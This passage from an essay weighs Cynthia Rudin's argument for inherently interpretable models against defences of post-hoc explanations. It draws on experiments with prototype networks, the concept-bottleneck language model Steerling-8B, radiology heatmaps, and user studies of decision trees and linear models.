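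½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w\*),

where ℓ(w\*) is the lowest loss, θ is the highest loss the analyst will accept, and H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. These models fill an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which cuts the ellipsoid with a flat plane. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the software warns that no good model can do without that prototype. The team also lets each prototype count only towards its own species, which with 200 species reduces the memory needed for H by a factor of 40,000.

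In one test, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 species and asked 31 online participants to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. Participants removed about 81 each, and the computation took 2.1 minutes on average, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point. In a second test, on images of skin lesions, they cut a network from 21 prototypes to 12, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software blocked the removal of one more prototype that looked irrelevant. When they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%.

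This example supports Rudin's claim that interpretable models are easier to troubleshoot, but it also shows a limit. The user can see that the network relies on something suspicious and still cannot remove it without a large loss. People also can only remove faults they can see, and the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, unlike the coloured squares, were invisible in the patches. Donnelly and colleagues cite Hoffmann and colleagues' paper among "standing concerns" that they leave to future versions of ProtoPNet. Work on the medical models continues, and the publication list on Duke University's *Cynthia D. Rudin* includes a 2026 paper on interpretable models for breast cancer prediction. Rudin also told AIhub that students are developing a new interpretability framework for computer vision.

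### What Rudin says about language models

Rudin is much less confident about language. In August 2026 she told AIhub that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. In Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, an undated interview that was online by January 2026, she said that interpretable technology is scalable and that her field has already built large interpretable models. She also called language the toughest frontier and compared a system like ChatGPT to a smoothie, in which one cannot tell where any ingredient went.

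The two statements are compatible. In the Gulan interview she says that researchers know how to interpret models of images and time series, but she excludes chatbots because interpretability has not even been defined for them. "Scalable" therefore refers to the size of the network and does not cover every kind of task. She seems to have become more cautious since the 2021 survey, which listed text among the data suited to disentangled neural networks, which keep different concepts in separate parts. She may have had smaller models in mind then.

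The admission limits the ban Rudin proposed in 2019, which applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. No such alternative to a language model can exist until someone defines interpretability for language models, so the ban would not stop a court or hospital from using a chatbot. She proposed stricter wording to Gulan, under which high-stakes users would need a compelling reason to use any black box.

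Rudin told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that ChatGPT had led her to worry about low-stakes applications too, because people cannot easily control a text generator they do not understand, and it may spread dangerous misinformation faster.

Many researchers are trying to understand these models after training. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as trying to reverse-engineer the computation inside a language model. Researchers look for groups of neurons that respond to a given subject, or for "circuits" that carry out a task. They test a circuit by disabling it to see whether performance changes.

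Papers that Rudin coauthored object to similar work on image networks. Chen and colleagues argue that prototypes chosen after training, by finding the images that most strongly activate part of a network, play no part in the network's calculation and may misrepresent it. Ma and colleagues object to methods that look for a direction in a network's internal space corresponding to a human concept, because ordinary training does not make a concept gather in one place. Two concepts may therefore share a direction, or the direction may mean nothing. The second objection applies fairly directly to language models. The first is weaker against work on circuits, because researchers can test whether a model uses a circuit by disabling it, though this does not prove that they have described its function correctly.

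### Steerling-8B

Rudin's approach would build the concepts in during training. The developer Guide Labs has tried this with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) share her complaint about explaining models after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they argue that ordinary training does nothing to keep a model's explanation tied to its computation.

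Guide Labs' design adapts the concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a network predict using concepts with human-readable names. In the original version, one part of the network scores an input on each concept, and a second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. This requires training data labelled with the concepts, but no large enough list of concepts existed for language. Guide Labs therefore built a system that extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

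Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It learns by restoring masked words in a text instead of always predicting the next one. The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step, which scores every possible output word. A fixed list of concepts cannot capture everything in language, so the model also has a channel for unnamed information and a residual for what remains. The final step is additive, so each word's score splits exactly into contributions. Suppose a word scores 8, with 5.5 coming from named concepts and 2.5 from everything else. A user can see both amounts and strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output without retraining the model.

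Masking also helps measure how much an input word matters, which one can test by hiding the word and seeing how the output changes. Most models never encounter missing words in training, so the result may be misleading, but Steerling-8B has learned to handle them. Its developer says the model can also trace an output to related training data.

Guide Labs trained next-word and masked-word models, each with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing budgets to measure how the layer affects performance. Madsen and colleagues report a small performance penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, and a larger share of each prediction passed through the concepts. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and the team calculates that this would fall below 1% in the largest models.

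On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap may reflect less training and a different training method as well as the concept layer, so this comparison cannot show how much of it is due to interpretability. The paired scaling tests are better evidence on that point, and the best evidence so far against the assumption that interpretability must reduce performance more as language models grow. However, applying their result to models far larger than eight billion parameters is an extrapolation.

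Whether Steerling-8B counts as interpretable depends on which of Rudin's standards is used. It meets her general definition, since the concept layer is a constraint that makes predictions easier to follow. It is not fully interpretable in the survey's sense, because people cannot follow how the transformer turns a text into concept scores. A user might learn that a concept such as "drug interactions" raised the score of a word, but not why the concept scored highly or whether the model's medical reasoning was sound. People cannot follow ProtoPNet's convolutional network either, yet Rudin calls that design interpretable. If she accepts an opaque first stage for images, she needs a reason other than opacity to reject one for text.

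Part of each prediction also bypasses the named concepts. This problem is similar to the one Rudin sees in an explanation that is right only 90% of the time. But here the size of the unexplained part can be calculated for each prediction, although what it contains remains unknown.

The concept names may also mislead, as prototype patches can. Kim and colleagues cite Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that the concepts learned by earlier bottleneck models did not match the real concepts they were named after. Guide Labs reports that the match between its concepts and their labels improves with scale, but it built the model, assembled the concept list, chose the measures and ran the tests itself. An outside team could adapt Hoffmann and colleagues' approach by changing a text in ways no reader would think important and checking whether the named concepts stay the same.

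## Whether explanations of black boxes still have a use

Defenders of post-hoc explanation mostly accept Rudin's point that explanations only approximate the black box, but they deny that this makes them useless.

### Explanations as simplifications

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, compare explanations to idealised models in science. Following the philosopher Páez, they point out that simulations and thought experiments help scientists understand the world even though they are literally false. Similarly, a rough account of a diagnostic system might help a doctor predict how its output would change if a patient's test results were different. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at such predictions.

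They also accuse critics of a double standard. Medicine relies all the time on doctors' accounts of their own decisions, even though these accounts can be biased or overconfident and often don't match how the doctors reached those decisions.

Neither comparison fully answers Rudin. A physicist who ignores friction knows roughly when it matters, but a doctor with an approximate explanation does not know which patients the explanation is wrong about. A hospital may also be able to replace a black box with an interpretable model, an option it does not have with a doctor's brain.

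Hatherley and colleagues concede that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which researchers obtained reassuring explanations from untrained models, and others in which people performed worse with explanations than without. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, also found both positive and negative effects. Hatherley and colleagues suggest safeguards, such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

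### What heatmaps did for radiologists

Their main evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions. Every radiologist saw a score from the same AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a kind of saliency map, for each image.

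Radiologists worked with the AI in both groups, so the experiment measures what the heatmap adds, although Hatherley and colleagues describe the comparison as being with the black box system alone. The radiologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesion images and the share of clear images labeled correctly, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. The gain was 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.3. The AI alone scored 82.2%.

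The whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, which implies the share of clear images labelled correctly rose from about 68% to about 77%. That is roughly four fewer false alarms among the 43 clear images, which could spare patients unnecessary scans.

Hatherley and colleagues also quote a statement that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Only the first half is true of the radiologists. Those with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without, but they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7%. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five images, so this second difference may be due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

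The full statement does fit a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which 48 Siemens factory workers looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions and had a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 86.4% and 88.6% for workers without them. Rudin complains that a saliency map shows only which part of an image a network is using. That may have been enough for these workers, because someone who knows where to look can see whether a component is missing, whereas a faint shadow on a lung is harder to confirm.

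Both experiments compared showing a heatmap with showing no explanation. Neither included an interpretable network such as ProtoPNet, so the experiments are evidence that post-hoc explanations can help, but not that they help more than Rudin's alternative would.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a narrower case, for scientific research only. Biologists who train a model on patient data usually want to learn about the disease rather than the model. An explanation that matches the model imperfectly can still suggest a hypothesis for them to test. Oh acknowledges a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. The defence therefore depends on testing the hypothesis. A defendant or loan applicant gets no such test, so Oh's argument hardly affects Rudin's claims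 about high-stakes decisions.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

An accurate description of how a model uses its features should contain enough information to reproduce the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a measurement. They trained four kinds of black box, including boosted trees and neural networks, on 13 real tabular datasets, and explained them with SHAP, LIME and two methods that plot curves. They then proceeded as follows:

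1. For each feature, they obtained a curve showing how the prediction changes with the feature's value. A partial dependence plot gives this directly, by setting the feature to a chosen value in every case and averaging the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects, the other curve method, uses only small changes around real cases. SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so the researchers sorted the cases into 20 groups by feature value and averaged within each group.
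2. For a new case, they read off each curve and added the results: prediction = baseline + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ), where cⱼ is the curve for feature j and xⱼ is the case's value for that feature.
3. They compared the sum with the black box's prediction and with the real outcome, using data they had held back.

They fitted only the baseline, so any success is due to the explanation. As a check, they shuffled the values along each curve, and the rebuilt predictions became worse than always guessing the average.

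AUC applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so the scores below can come from only eight of the 13 datasets.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

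Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's position, though they do not claim to settle the matter. The black box was the most accurate model, so replacing it with the additive model would reduce accuracy. The SHAP curves also recovered nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model did, so an organisation could keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They add that this kind of score cannot measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

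But the same figures can support Rudin, because the explanations leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of features. If a drug is dangerous only for patients who are over 70 and also have kidney disease, the curves for age and kidney disease would each rise a little, but neither would show that the danger lies in the combination.

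Selbæk and Hammer prove a version of this themselves. When features are independent, the summed partial dependence curves are the best additive summary of the model, and explaining a black box this way loses the same information as fitting an additive model. The additive model scored slightly higher than the SHAP curves, and its curves are what it computes, so someone who wants to understand the whole prediction loses nothing by using it. Choosing the black box for its extra 0.017 of AUC means accepting that these explanations do not account for that gain.

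The explanations were also less faithful than the AUC figures suggest. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, and those from LIME for 54%. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that dependence between features lowers this measure by only 1% to 2%, but their estimate comes from synthetic data with mild correlations. On the real datasets, adjusting the weights of the partial dependence curves raised their score by about 15%, from 0.702 to 0.805, so dependence probably caused more distortion there.

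The comparison also included few interpretable models. A small decision tree can show combinations of features directly, as the seven-leaf tree for the FICO data did, but Selbæk and Hammer did not test one. The gap of 0.017 is thus the performance lost by using a purely additive model on these datasets, and it may overstate the performance lost by requiring interpretability. Their method also does not check whether people understand an explanation. They note that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

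### People who misread transparent models

Rudin's case assumes that people who can see how a model works will understand it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two surveys of 168 people each. School staff saw models that predict whether a student will fail, and people who work in property rental and leasing saw models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest shown with or without SHAP explanations. They had to predict each model's output for a given student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

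Interpretable models gave participants no significant advantage on either task, with p-values between 0.087 and 0.296. Participants also found them more confusing than the black boxes. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded people.

The individual models differed more than these averages show. In the housing survey, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the black box without SHAP explanations. With SHAP, they predicted the black box about as well as the tree. This is some evidence for post-hoc explanations, but in the education survey people predicted the black box best without SHAP.

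People who saw trees did worst on the question about the most important feature. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom. In the housing survey, the 76 people who saw the tree split mainly among three features, with 30, 24 and 20 votes, while 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula chose the same feature. All participants had received a list of how important each feature was to their model, so the tree diagram seems to have led people away from an answer they had been given.

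That list also weakens the comparison with black boxes, because even the people without SHAP had some explanation of the model. The question confused some participants, who named the most important feature for the particular student or house they saw. Bell and colleagues also suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. On housing, 85% of the quarter of houses that the best black box ranked most likely to sell above the threshold did so, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. But that black box was a boosted-tree model that no participant saw. The random forest in the survey scored 78%, the same as the tree.

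In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) cite the mistake of assuming that a decision tree's top feature matters most as an example of why transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. The top feature splits all the cases once, but another feature may appear in several lower branches and affect the predictions more. Readers need technical knowledge to see this, and many people affected by a model lack it.

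Sokol and Vogt agree with Rudin that explanations built from a separate model are unsuitable for high-stakes uses, because nothing guarantees that they are true to the original. They propose using a transparent model, not a black box, and having software extract explanations from the model itself. For example, two neighbouring leaves of a loan-approval tree show exactly what an applicant would have to change to get a different answer. Such an explanation is post-hoc because it is produced after training, but it is completely faithful to the model. They conclude that the source of an explanation matters more than when it is produced.

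Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a more serious problem in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some could see the model's formula. People who saw a formula with only two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right.

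The experimenters then showed them a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model predicted an inflated price of $1.5 million. People who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. Overall, people who saw a formula corrected the error less than those who did not. The result recurred in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, in which people made their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in a fourth, except when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual.

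These results count against Rudin's claim that errors are easier to find in a simple model, since the cause of this error was on the screen. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested lay people who saw each apartment briefly, and the hidden model used the same linear formula as the visible one. They did not test whether an analyst who can study a model for days finds more faults in a simple model than in a neural network. Expertise may not be enough either, because in a study they cite, by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists overtrusted and misused both generalized additive models and SHAP.

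### Rudin's exceptions, 2019 to 2026

In her 2019 article, Rudin granted that explanations are sometimes useful, although she thought many of them should be called summaries of predictions. She thereby concedes much of Oh's point, since a summary can suggest a hypothesis. She concedes only part of what Hatherley and colleagues argue, because they want doctors to use explanations to justify decisions about individual patients, and a summary may be wrong about a particular patient.

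The 2021 survey's remark that interpretable models need neither LIME nor SHAP assumes that people read such models correctly. In Bell and colleagues' study, people could see the whole decision tree, and many still misjudged it. The remark answers those who would add an approximate explanation to an already transparent model, but it does not rule out the exact explanations that Sokol and Vogt propose.

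By 2024 Rudin had accepted black boxes when the model is perfectly accurate, when the task requires no reasons, or when there is no practical alternative. No model can predict noisy outcomes such as rearrest or loan default perfectly, so the first exception has little bearing on the main dispute. The third concedes much more. It could cover language models, which she says nobody yet knows how to make interpretable. It also makes post-hoc explanations more relevant, because a hospital with no interpretable option has to decide whether a heatmap is better than no explanation.

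In August 2026, Rudin held that black boxes are generally fine where errors matter little or a person can fix them. She had set the same limits by 2021. Radiologists can look at an X-ray and disagree with the AI, but those in Senoner and colleagues' experiment did not correct more than 40% of its wrong predictions, with or without heatmaps. The exception for errors a person can fix is safe only where there is evidence that people actually correct them.

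None of these replies deals with Selbæk and Hammer's example of a black box that is slightly more accurate than the interpretable model. Rudin would probably expect a better search for an interpretable model to close the gap. If the gap remained, the ban she proposed in 2019 would not apply.

Rudin's replies are weakest against the objection that readers can misunderstand an interpretable model. She could say that interpretability depends on the field and its users, so a model that its users misread is not yet interpretable for them and needs a better design. But designers would then have to test their models on users, and her group's comparisons on recidivism and credit data measured accuracy rather than how well users understood the models. A misread transparent model still has one advantage over a black box with an approximate explanation, because a defence lawyer or an auditor can work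 through the formula and show that an official misunderstood it.
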